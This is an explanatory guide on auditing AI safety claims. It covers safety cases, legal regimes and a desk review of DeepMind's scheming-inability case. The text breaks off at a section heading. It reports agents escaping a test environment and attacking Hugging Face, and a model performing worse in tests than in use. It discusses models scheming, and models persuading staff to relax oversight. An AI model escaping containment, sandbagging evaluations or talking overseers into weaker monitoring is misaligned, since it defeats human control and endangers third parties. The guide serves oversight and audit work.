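# Auditing AI Safety Claims That Have No Documented Derivation

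## What a safety case is, and what it means for a claim to lack a derivation

Companies that develop advanced AI systems publish claims about their safety, for instance that catastrophic risk is very low or that a safeguard blocks nearly all harmful requests. To check such a claim, an auditor or regulator looks for its derivation, the recorded reasoning and evidence from which the claim follows. Often there is no such record. Nuclear power, aviation and other hazardous industries have a standard form for recording a derivation, called a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting.

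*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four components: the objectives a system must meet to count as safe enough, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which all of this holds. It puts most weight on the arguments. A folder of test results or a checklist of good practices the developer followed is not a safety case, because the reader still has to work out why the contents should add up to acceptable risk.

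### The parts of an argument

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of some particular thing. Evidence is an artefact that establishes facts, such as a test result or an evaluation report. The argument is the reasoning that leads from facts or smaller claims to the larger claim.

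A warrant is the stated reason why a piece of evidence supports a claim. The term comes from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) reproduces his model of inductive argument before turning to the diagrams engineers now use to lay out safety arguments. A defeater is a specific doubt that, if true, invalidates a step of the argument. "The testers used an older version of the model" is a defeater, but general unease about AI is not.

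Buhl and colleagues sketch a small safety case for an AI assistant, only to illustrate the form. It is an inability argument: the risk is acceptable because the assistant lacks the capability to do serious harm and would fail if it tried. Laid out as a tree, with warrants and one defeater written in for illustration, an argument of that kind looks like this:

- Claim: the assistant, open to anyone with a free account, does not pose unacceptable risk.
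  - Warrant: a system that cannot cause serious harm even when it attempts to does not pose unacceptable risk.
  - Sub-claim: a list of "red lines" (dangerous capabilities) covers every way in which the assistant could cause serious harm.
    - Evidence: a risk identification report and the record of a consultation with experts.
    - Warrant: the experts know the field well enough that a danger they all missed is unlikely.
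  - Sub-claim: the assistant crosses none of the red lines.
    - Evidence: an evaluation report and a report by outside testers who attacked the system.
    - Warrant: the testers drew out the best performance of which the assistant is capable, so it cannot do the tasks it failed.
    - Defeater: the assistant performs worse in tests than in ordinary use.

Suppose someone deletes the warrant under the last sub-claim. The evaluation report and the sub-claim are still there, so on a quick reading nothing seems to be missing. Readers tend to supply the reason themselves ("it failed the tests, so it can't do it") without noticing. But the defeater is an objection to that reason, and if the reason isn't written down, the safety case no longer contains the step that the defeater challenges.

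A published safety case template for AI puts evidence directly under the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack, with no argument between them. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), who come from the engineering tradition of safety assurance, point this out in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* and think the template misses a core aspect of the safety case method.

### From reactors to AI models

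Safety cases began in British nuclear regulation. In 1957 a plutonium production pile at Windscale caught fire, which led to the country's first Nuclear Installations Act and to a Nuclear Installations Inspectorate (*UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*, Nuclear Engineering International). Feakins and colleagues date the first formal introduction of safety cases to 1965, in the same industry.

In many other sectors, regulators long accepted a product if it followed the design rules. According to Buhl and colleagues, accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s discredited this approach, because a developer could follow every rule without assessing the safety of its system as a whole. Kelly (2003), in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management*, describes how responsibility then shifted back to developers and operators, who had to construct and present the argument for safety themselves.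 Rail, oil and gas, medicine and defence all took up the practice. In 2014 principles quoted in *Introduction to Safety Case Presentation*, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), Britain's present nuclear regulator, states the central demand that a safety case set out "the trail from safety claims through arguments to evidence", and a derivation is that trail.

Safety cases are widely used, but Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that they work, although practitioners mostly consider them effective. Critics they cite argue that a safety case can give false assurance because an adequate one is very difficult to write and difficult to review. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for a bureaucratic exercise that rubber-stamps the safety argument. Adding more documentation does not help. In June 2026 ONR, the nuclear regulator, replaced two of its guides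 for inspectors with one, and its *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) gives the wider aim as a return to practical, operational documents.

AI developers took up safety cases late, but then moved quickly. In 2024 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, made safety cases a research agenda. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since added them to their safety frameworks, the company-wide policies for managing severe risks. Anthropic also published sketches of the arguments it might make for future models, but warned that these were not full safety cases, which could easily run to hundreds of pages. In September 2026, OpenAI still called safety cases an "aspirational north star" in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. By 18 November, it listed them among the new processes it had introduced, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

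Feakins and colleagues object that much of the AI work uses the term "safety case" without following the established practice. An aircraft engine is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and the final tests are only one part of the argument for its safety. AI safety cases, they say, tend to start at the point of release and argue that the testers found nothing wrong. Buhl and colleagues do mention cases that a developer begins before the system exists and updates throughout its life, so the objection applies more to how AI safety cases are carried out than to the idea itself. Starting late matters for derivations because a developer who begins writing the argument after the model is finished has to find reasons for choices that other people made months earlier, some of which may never have had a reason.

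### An invented example

The following case is invented, and so are its numbers. A developer has put a safeguard around its model and publishes the claim that fewer than 1 in 100 harmful requests get past it. The auditor opens the file behind the claim and finds the results of 50 test attempts, none of them successful. The file contains nothing else. Three things are missing:

- Gap A, the number of attempts: why 50 attempts suffice for a claim about 1 in 100.
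- Gap B, likeness to real misuse: why these 50 attempts resemble what people who mean harm would send.
- Gap C, acceptability of the limit: why letting through just under 1 in 100 harmful requests would be acceptable.

Closing one gap does not close the others. If the developer ran ten thousand attempts that were all unlike real misuse, gap B would be no narrower. Gaps A and B are missing warrants between the evidence and the claim. Gap C is higher in the tree, between the claim and any conclusion that the safeguard is good enough to rely on, so it would remain even if the developer proved the figure of 1 in 100.

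Gap B is less severe in older industries. Lee and colleagues say that classical safety cases rely on predictability, meaning that the same inputs produce the same outputs and engineers understand how the components behave. A test result then applies fairly directly to other occasions. A large AI model's behaviour varies with the wording of a request, and some unexpected behaviours emerge only in testing that resembles deployment. So a developer who concludes "nearly all would fail" from "these 50 failed" has to state a reason for that step.

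Gap C is easy to overlook when a company has written its own limit into a policy and then met it. Buhl and colleagues insist that a safety case needs more than evidence that the developer kept to its safety framework. The developer must also justify the framework, including its choice of thresholds, and explain why staying within those thresholds keeps risk acceptable.

The invented file is thinner than most real ones, but its gaps are familiar. Maria Federica Martino Lena, a policy commentator, argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (2026) that developers take positions on what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that nobody compels them to disclose these as decisions. When to stop testing is close to gap A, and the meaning of "safe" is close to gap C. A conclusive evaluation would need answers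 to both A and B.

### Five conditions that look alike from outside

To the auditor, gap A appears as a blank in a file. It could have arisen in at least five different ways, and each requires different work.

A claim may lack a derivation because nobody ever made one. For example, an engineer may have run 50 attempts because that was how many fit into an afternoon, and no one asked whether 50 was enough. A request for the reasoning will probably still produce some, because a competent member of staff can write a plausible justification in an hour. The auditor should treat that justification as a new argument, date it from the day someone wrote it, and test it on its merits. Even if the argument is good, it cannot show that the developer had grounds for the claim when it published the claim.

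A claim may also lack a documented derivation because someone worked it out but never recorded it. For example, a statistician may have derived the number on a whiteboard, and the team agreed to it before the board was wiped. The reasoning then exists only in a few people's memories, so the auditor should question them soon, before they forget or leave. The auditor should also check their accounts against any surviving dated records, such as a calendar entry or the settings in a test script, because an honest recollection and one invented for the auditor can sound much the same.

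A lost derivation was once written down, so the auditor can search for it in backups, old email attachments, or the papers of a reviewer who received a copy. A surviving copy is far better evidence than anyone's memory of the contents. If the search fails, the loss is worth recording, and the auditor has reason to ask which other records disappeared with it.

A developer may also have a derivation but refuse to show it, perhaps because the memo containing it explains how the safeguard works and would help people defeat it. Reconstructing the argument from scratch would waste effort and, worse, might produce a sound argument that is not the one the developer relied on. The auditor instead needs access to the memo, through a legal power, a confidentiality agreement, or a trusted third party who may read it. Until one of these is in place, the auditor has only the developer's word that the memo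 exists, and a developer without a memo could make the same claim. *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* (Tang, 2026) makes a similar complaint about the safety assessments that developers publish at release, which is that no outsider can confirm that the inspected system is the one in use or that the transcript is complete.

Finally, the derivation may exist and be wrong. Say the memo takes the figure of 50 from an earlier test that had a much looser limit. While the memo stays inside the company, an auditor can't tell this case from any other claim with no published derivation. Once the auditor has the memo, the work becomes technical. The auditor has to find the faulty step, state the defeater, and check which other claims depend on the same step. An auditor who only asks whether documents exist will miss the error, because the file is complete. The worry about paper safety applies most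 directly to this case.

An auditor who mistakes a withheld derivation for a missing one may commission months of needless testing, while one who makes the opposite mistake could spend months negotiating for access to a memo that nobody wrote. Several conditions can also apply to a single claim. In the invented case, the developer might never have thought about A, might be withholding its reasons on B, and might have settled C in a meeting without minutes, so the auditor has to diagnose each gap separately.

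### Unsupported is not the same as false

An unsupported claim is a safety claim whose derivation is missing or incomplete. It may still be true. Suppose the developer claims, without a derivation, that fewer than 1 in 100 harmful requests get past the hypothetical safeguard. The actual rate depends on the safeguard and the requests, not on what the developer filed, and it might be as low as 1 in 10,000. A claim with a full and careful derivation can also be false.

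A missing derivation still matters a good deal. Buhl and colleagues describe a safety case as starting from the assumption that the system is unsafe until the developer argues convincingly otherwise. Because the developer has to do the persuading, a regulator can refuse to rely on the figure of 1 in 100 without taking a view on whether it is right.

A missing derivation can sometimes be weak evidence against a claim. If a developer keeps careful derivations for its other claims but has none for this one, an auditor may reasonably wonder whether someone tried to write it and did not like the result. That is a reason to look harder, but the auditor can still write only that the developer has not shown the claim to be true. To write that the claim is false, the auditor would need evidence about the safeguard itself, such as realistic harmful requests getting through at a rate clearly above 1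 in 100.

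## Who can demand the reasoning, and what it is judged against

An auditor who opens the invented file and sees 50 test results with no reasoning can record that gap as a finding only if the file falls short of a criterion, which is a law, a standard or a commitment that the developer has published. If no criterion required the developer to explain why 50 attempts were enough, the auditor can still report that the claim is unsupported and decline to rely on it, but can't write that the developer broke a rule.

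An auditor can report a missing derivation as a finding only if the rules require the company to give reasons for its safety claims. Some rules instead require test results, and others require a description of the company's procedures.

The rule requiring documented reasoning can come from the developer itself. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European requirements, OpenAI commits to documenting its justification for accepting a model's systemic risks (roughly, its risks of severe, large-scale harm) and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification may no longer hold. An auditor who found no such justification for a released model could base a finding on this commitment alone. But the framework's risk assessments apply to models that OpenAI has deployed externally, and only in some cases to internal use, so a claim about how safely the company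 tests an unreleased model might fall outside it. The framework also leaves the decision on whether a model has reached a danger threshold to a "holistic judgment", so a document could meet the commitment without showing each step of the reasoning.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act covers providers of general-purpose AI models, the models behind chatbots and agents. The authorities began enforcing it against them on 2 August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Every provider must document certain information and supply it to the authorities. Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks such as chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces these duties.

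Under *Article 91*, in the European Commission's online text of the Act, the Commission may request the documents that the Act obliges a provider to draw up, and any additional information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and mention the fines for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The provider "shall supply the information requested". A scientific panel that advises the Commission can also prompt a request.

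The provision on additional information is the useful one when a derivation is missing. Suppose the invented developer was under these duties and sent the AI Office its 50 results. If the AI Office had to know why 50 attempts were enough before it could judge compliance, it could ask, and the developer would have to answer. If the developer came up with its reasoning only after the request but claimed to have used it all along, it would be supplying misleading information. Under *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (ai-act-law.eu), the Commission may fine a provider that intentionally or negligently does this or ignores a request, up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

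According to the European Commission's text of Article 92, the AI Office may evaluate a model to check compliance when the information it gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. It may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, in particular after an alert from the scientific panel, even if the documents are sufficient. The Commission may appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code.

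The requirement that a developer write down why it considers the remaining risk acceptable comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, not from either article. Providers can follow this voluntary code to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety and security chapter requires signatories to give the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report for each model the chapter covers. The report must justify in detail why the systemic risks are acceptable, including the safety margins the signatory used. It must also state the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold and describe how the signatory decided to proceed.

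Among the regimes compared here, the Code comes closest to requiring a derivation. If the invented safeguard were part of a signatory's case for release, a file with no reason for accepting the limit of 1 in 100 (gap C) would fall short of the Code. Gaps A and B can also be judged against the Code, which requires evaluations to have internal and external validity. Internal validity means that a test supports the conclusion drawn from it, which depends partly on the number of attempts. External validity means that the result carries over to conditions outside the test.

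The Model Report goes to the AI Office, and an outside auditor without an official mandate has no right to read it. A provider that hasn't signed the Code may comply with the Act by other means. The AI Office would then have to base its finding on the Act's more general duties, which is harder.

### American state laws and the White House Accord

American states rely more on publication. *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025), by the law firm Jenner & Block, describes California's SB 53 as the first law in the country to regulate developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models. The law requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it. When the developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, along with the results. A summary can satisfy this duty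 while leaving out most of the reasoning.

The framework can close part of that gap. OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under SB 53, so California can enforce its commitment to document a justification. A competitor whose framework promised less would have fewer enforceable obligations. This gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks, and an auditor comparing two developers under SB 53 may be judging them against quite different criteria.

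SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances. A dated derivation would be good evidence for that exemption. Without one, the developer would have to show by other means that its statement was reasonable. Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

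SB 53 has no equivalent of Article 91. To obtain unpublished reasoning, the attorney general has to subpoena documents or testimony under the office's general powers. Developers may redact trade secrets from what they publish, but they must keep the unredacted version for five years, so the attorney general should be able to obtain at least that version.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and places an oversight office inside the state's Department of Financial Services. Illinois SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028. Unlike publication or a subpoena, a yearly audit would have an outsider examine a developer's records even when no incident had prompted a review.

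Two California bills introduced in 2025 concern AI auditors. SB 813 would have the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and in its early form it gave certified developers some protection in lawsuits over harm. AB 1405 would have AI auditors enrol with the state and would give people a way to report an auditor's misconduct. As introduced, neither bill included a general requirement that developers record the reasoning behind a safety claim.

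At the federal level, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. According to the National Law Review, companies agree to four layers of control: their own monitoring of models, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that oversees the reports. The commitments are voluntary, and no agency supervises them or penalizes companies for breaking them. The Accord does not set auditor qualifications or testing methods, or require results to be published.

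An auditor can still use a published commitment as a criterion. If a signatory never hired an external evaluator, the auditor could record that as a finding against the Accord. A missing derivation would not be such a finding, because the companies promised working controls but did not promise to record why those controls make the risk acceptable.

| Regime | What the developer must write down | Who can ask for more | Consequence of not complying |
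|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Technical documentation; more for models with systemic risk | The Commission, through the AI Office | Fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Model Report with a detailed justification for accepting the risk | The AI Office | None under the Code itself; the Act still applies |
| California SB 53 | Published framework; summaries of risk assessments | The attorney general, by subpoena | Penalty of up to $1 million per violation |
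| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Published framework; reports of serious incidents | Oversight office; the attorney general | Penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat |
| White House Accord (voluntary) | Nothing specific | The company's chosen auditor and its board committee | None |

### Enforcement so far

The Commission used Article 91 within a month of gaining the power to enforce it. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, dates the first requests to 24 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, which seems less likely because it was a Saturday.

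One set of requests concerned safety and security, including outside evaluations of models and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, confirmed the requests in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* but did not name the recipients. Mätzler adds that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55, which covers evaluating and reducing those risks. A question about the grounds for a safety claim would belong with these extra questions.

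The requests were titled "Simple request for information", which could mislead a recipient into thinking a reply is optional. For certain AI systems that the AI Office also supervises, a company may leave a simple request unanswered, and it risks a fine only if its reply is incorrect or misleading. Mondaq describes Article 91 requests to providers of general-purpose models as binding, unlike these simple requests. The text of the Act supports that reading, because Article 91 obliges the provider to answer and has no exception for simple requests.

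The AI Office has also opened other routes to information, including a tool for whistleblowers and a channel for businesses that build on someone else's model. The whistleblower tool may matter for derivations because, when a developer says that a memo is confidential or that nobody wrote one, an employee may be the only person outside management who knows whether that is true.

California's enforcement began after OpenAI's agents, running on experimental models, got out of their test environment in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The state served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in September, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), and sued the company on 16 November.

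The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* challenges OpenAI's published safety claims. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight, with robust monitoring and test environments secure enough to contain them. It also alleges that these statements misled customers and the public, that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies, and that it kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were insufficient.

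No court has ruled on these allegations, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press, in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge every major lab has identified. He also pointed to the technical and independent reports published since the attack.

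California alleges that the assurances were misleading, which is a stronger claim than that they lack a derivation, so it needs evidence of how OpenAI actually ran its tests. The attack provides some of that evidence, but the same method wouldn't work on an unsupported claim when no incident has occurred yet. The suit's caption cites California's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance and does not mention SB 53, so the suit does not yet test whether the attorney general can use a company's published framework to demand the company's reasoning.

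The suit shows what a refusal can look like. California alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with a small amount of public information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. It also says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents. IBTimes UK notes that these are cases the company itself reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. OpenAI said in a statement in NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) that it had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to.

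If California's account is right, the state still lacks the information months after the attack and has had to make the alleged stonewalling part of a larger lawsuit. The Commission could treat a comparable failure to answer under Article 91 as an infringement in itself. It has yet to show how firmly it will use that power, and a provider with a large enough turnover may choose to pay a fine rather than disclose. Other American states are pressing too, including Pennsylvania, which joined a coalition of 15 demanding transparency from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

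### Should private auditors do the checking?

Governments have few people who can assess the reasoning a developer produces, so one proposal is to license private firms to do it. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI governance nonprofit, wants government to set outcome-based safety standards and license independent verification organisations to certify developers against them. Developers who opt in would gain partial protection from liability. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed a similar system in 2023, in which private regulators could impose their own penalties.

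Supporters expect private auditors to bring expertise and speed. The case for expertise is fairly strong. Developers know things about their systems that regulators don't, and the National Law Review argues that a duty to have effective controls and independent tests may age better than detailed technical rules. But a government can hire private experts without letting developers choose them, and Article 92 already allows the Commission to appoint independent experts for its own evaluations. The need for expertise is therefore a reason to use private auditors, but it doesn't settle who should select and pay them.

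Speed is a more doubtful advantage. In the invented case, suppose one licensed firm asks the developer to justify its 50 attempts and another accepts them without asking. The second firm will finish sooner and charge less. Some of the speed that supporters hope for may come from better tools and experienced staff, but some may come from asking fewer questions. A developer choosing between the firms would find it hard to tell the difference and might not try to.

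Keller Scholl, an independent policy analyst, bases his objection on this incentive. *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* compares the proposed verification organisations to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans. If an agency's employee thought a package didn't deserve the top rating, the bank could go to a more compliant competitor. The agencies had government certification, as the verification organisations would, but it did little to restrain them. Any penalty would come years later and be too small to threaten the firm, while strictness lost them business immediately.

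The comparison with credit ratings fits the proposal well because the developer would choose and pay the auditor. The problem may be worse in AI, since defaults on bad loans eventually expose bad ratings, while catastrophes are rare. A verification organisation could certify unsafe models for years without a visible failure, and a regulator that judged it by outcomes would have little evidence. The regulator could instead sample certificates, read the reasoning behind each, and withdraw the licence of a firm that had accepted a figure such as 50 attempts without asking the reason for it. That only works if firms have to record their reasoning, so the licensing scheme would need a rule requiring documented derivations, which most of the laws on developers lack.

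Another remedy is to assign auditors at random, so that a developer can't choose a lenient one. Scholl acknowledges that this was suggested as part of the solution for rating agencies, but he thinks it would destroy the competition that is supposed to make auditors improve. It seems that competition could survive, because a regulator could give more assignments to firms whose past work held up under review. Firms would then compete on quality instead of for the developer's favour. But the regulator would need people who can judge the work, and a shortage of them was a main reason for turning to private firms.

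Scholl's criticism also applies to existing arrangements that involve no licensing. In November 2026 OpenAI chose four outside evaluators, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, linking this to its commitments under the Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. They will work inside the company on terms agreed with it. Nothing suggests that these evaluators are lenient, but the company selected them. If a certificate also brings legal protection, a lenient audit benefits the developer more, because it saves money in court as well as effort. Removing that protection would weaken the motive to seek a lenient auditor, but it would also remove developers' main reason to opt in.

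*The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) argues that external audits are better than internal ones but need credible standards, which industry can't supply on its own. The paper distinguishes standards for AI systems from standards for how auditors carry out audits, and proposes an independent board to maintain the auditing standards, as such bodies do in aviation, nuclear energy and accounting. Auditors would examine how a developer builds and tests its models as well as the finished product, since some problems, such as tampering with training data, may leave no visible trace in the final model.

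A standards board would make it harder to shop for a lenient auditor. If its standard required every auditor to ask why the number of attempts was sufficient, no audit firm could win business by skipping the question. The standard would also give auditors a criterion, which the law does not. Yet accounting has long had standards, and Scholl draws some of his examples of failed auditing from it, including a fine of just $745,000 for the accountants of the collapsed cryptocurrency exchange FTX. A common standard also does not settle who pays the auditor.

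It is also hard to decide how detailed the standard should be. Manheim and colleagues argue that fixed rules go out of date too fast, citing changes to ChatGPT's underlying model and modes of use within a year. They would rather empower auditors and a board than write down procedures. But the more an audit depends on the auditor's judgement, the more a developer gains by picking an auditor whose judgement suits it. A duty to record the derivation might avoid some of this problem, because it can stay the same while test methods change. The standard would require the developer to write down why 50 attempts are enough, and the auditor to write down why that reason is acceptable, without having to set a minimum number itself. Someone whom the developer doesn't pay could then check both explanations.

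## Tracing a claim back to its grounds on paper

Once the auditor knows which criterion applies, the next job is to read what the developer has written. A desk review uses documents alone, with no interviews and no access to the model. It can't recover reasoning that nobody wrote down, but it can locate the steps that lack a reason, so that the auditor's later questions to the developer are specific. The work has seven steps:

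1. Extract every safety claim, including claims that the developer only implies.
2. Fix what each claim covers: its terms, the system, the setting and the period for which it holds.
3. Draw the argument that leads from the evidence to the claim.
4. Write down the warrant for each step, or mark it absent.
5. Open every source the developer cites and check that it supports the step.
6. List the defeaters.
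7. Draw up possible routes to harm independently and compare them with the developer's.

The auditor should draft a list of routes to harm before studying the developer's list, because it is hard to think about dangers independently after reading someone else's account of them. Only the comparison of the two lists has to wait until the end.

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind argued that the model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, report what happened when outsiders went through it. Six reviewers each worked about one day a week for three months, roughly four person-months in total. They had little contact with DeepMind, which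 clarified the intent of its main claim beforehand and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. (METR worked more closely with Anthropic when it reviewed that company's risk reports.)

The reviewers set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy. They recommend this attitude because people who write a safety case tend to look for confirmation. They also praised DeepMind for being unusually explicit about the structure of its argument and some of its weaknesses. A desk review can only find fault with reasoning that a developer has published, so a count of faults is a poor way to compare DeepMind with a company that published less.

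### Extracting the claims

A developer's statement that a model cannot do something is easy to recognise as a claim, but many claims take other forms. *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation* (Samadi, 2026) counts any statement that asserts, implies or licenses the judgement that a system is acceptably safe. On this definition, a table of test scores can be a claim if it leads readers to conclude that a risk is under control. The auditor should write out an implied claim as a full sentence and note that the wording is the auditor's own.

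In *Safety First! Modelling Requirements from GPT-5 System Card using Lightweight Safety Models*, Khuu, Lacroix and colleagues (2026) extracted the claims from OpenAI's system card for GPT-5. A system card is a developer's description of a model's behaviour, tests and safeguards. Two annotators, one experienced in AI safety practice and the other in machine learning, marked the claims without judging whether they were true. They then reached agreement with a third expert in about ten hours of meetings. They found 74 claims and worked back from these to 22 requirements that OpenAI appeared to be trying to meet but had never listed as requirements.

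OpenAI had spread its evidence unevenly. Of the 74 claims on the list, 29 concerned chemical and biological capabilities and only one concerned fairness. That one gave the results of a single bias benchmark and did not define fairness. OpenAI discussed chemical and biological risks together, but when Khuu and colleagues drew the arguments separately, the chemical one had much less support. It rested on one threshold assessment and the safeguards, while the biological one had three further lines of support. A reader of the combined discussion could easily have thought the biological evidence also supported the chemical claim.

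Their definition of a claim covers statements about what a model can or cannot do and about threats the developer has mitigated. It would probably exclude a statement that a committee reviewed the release, though that also reassures readers. Samadi's wider definition is safer for a first pass, since the auditor can easily strike out irrelevant claims later.

In the invented case, the developer's one published sentence implies at least two more claims: that the safeguard is running wherever people use the model, and that the developer can tell a harmful request from a harmless one.

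### Fixing what the claim covers

For each ambiguous term in the GPT-5 card, Khuu and colleagues recorded whether OpenAI had defined it or they had supplied the meaning themselves. OpenAI had defined "deception" but not "safeguard". Auditors could usefully do the same, because whenever they supply a meaning, they risk judging a claim the developer never made.

DeepMind's main claim was that a model in a given deployment "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", meaning that it had goals its developers did not intend. The safety case never defined "severe harm". In another paper, DeepMind described severe harms as incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and left society to decide the exact threshold. The reviewers therefore had to set their own threshold of losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.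 They drew these figures from New York's RAISE Act and a British government scale for security risks.

The wording of the claim also varied. In the abstract, DeepMind called the model "almost certainly incapable", but in its diagram of the argument it wrote "could not". The text was about harm through scheming, while the claim in the diagram covered any severe harm a misaligned model might cause. The reviewers took the broader wording to be deliberate, since DeepMind assumed that its oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. But DeepMind had argued only for the narrower claim. The difference matters to the audit because a model that wrecks a system through an honest error is a counterexample only to the broader claim.

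DeepMind supplied no system model, a description of the system's parts and how they interact. The reviewers built one with eleven components, including the people who set tasks and approve results, the software that gives the model its memory and tools, and the monitors and logs. DeepMind mainly tested one component, the core language model, but the others can add to what the model can do. For example, a model with memory that persists between sessions could gradually accumulate information about its surroundings that it couldn't have worked out in one session.

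The setting was "internal deployment". That could mean use within Google DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and products such as Android and Chrome that billions of people rely on. The second reading allows far more routes to severe harm. DeepMind did not say which teams would use the model or who would oversee them.

In their main text, the reviewers ask for a period of validity and a justification for it, as though DeepMind had given neither. An appendix states more exactly that DeepMind did limit the case to "immediate successors" within four months, but tied this to no measurable condition that would end it. The missing condition is a serious gap because DeepMind's ordinary product work could undermine the case. Planning and an understanding of its own situation make a model more useful to customers, but the safety case relied on the model lacking these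 abilities.

### Drawing the argument

The reviewers drew the argument in claims-argument-evidence (CAE) notation. Each claim is a node in a diagram. An argument node beneath it explains how the smaller claims or evidence below support it, and a side-claim next to the argument gives the warrant for that step. Even at the bottom of the diagram, an argument has to connect the evidence to the claim directly above it.

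Assurance 2.0, a method that Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby set out in 2021, uses this notation. Its standard is that confidence in a claim should be "indefeasible", meaning that no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the review, describes the checks. A positive account covers whether the steps fit together logically, whether each warrant justifies its step and applies in the real world, and whether the evidence exists and supports the claim above it. A negative account collects the defeaters. An assessment of the remaining risk follows both, once the argument is mature enough.

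Simplified, and with the labels DeepMind put on its evidence, the argument for Gemini 2.5 Pro looks like this:

- Claim: the model could not cause severe harm, even if misaligned.
  - Sub-claim: to cause severe harm, a misaligned model needs both top human-level stealth and basic situational awareness (knowing facts about itself and its deployment, and being able to use them).
    - Support for the need for stealth: humans under default oversight cannot cause severe harm ("threat modelling and examples"), and oversight of the model will be at least as strong.
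    - Support for the need for awareness: expert consensus.
  - Sub-claim: the model lacks at least one of these abilities.
    - Evidence on stealth: five evaluations, with human results for comparison.
    - Evidence on awareness: eleven evaluations.

H stands for severe harm, S for stealth and A for awareness. DeepMind's premises are "if H, then both S and A" and "not S, or not A". Together they imply "not H". The logic is valid, so any fault has to be in the premises.

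The reviewers objected to the "or". CAE guidance discourages arguments that rest on either of two sub-claims, because an assessor often needs both to be confident enough. The reviewers also listed reasons to think that one ability might be enough. A stealthy model with no situational awareness might find the information it needs in its instructions, and an aware model with no stealth might persuade staff to relax their oversight. If either ability is enough, the first premise becomes "if H, then S or A", and DeepMind has to show that the model lacks both.

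But the "or" also makes DeepMind's argument somewhat harder to refute. If stealth turned out to be unnecessary for severe harm, but awareness was necessary and the model lacked it, the conclusion would still follow. An auditor who refutes only the premise about stealth should therefore not report that the whole case has failed. This is easier to see in a diagram than in prose.

After drawing the diagram, the auditor writes in the warrants. The reviewers found many of them missing. For instance, DeepMind claimed that its test tasks reflect the stealth a model would need for real scheming, and attached the evaluation materials directly to that claim with no argument connecting them. Where a warrant is missing, the auditor should write "absent" rather than supply one, which would hide the gap from later readers.

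### Following one premise to the bottom

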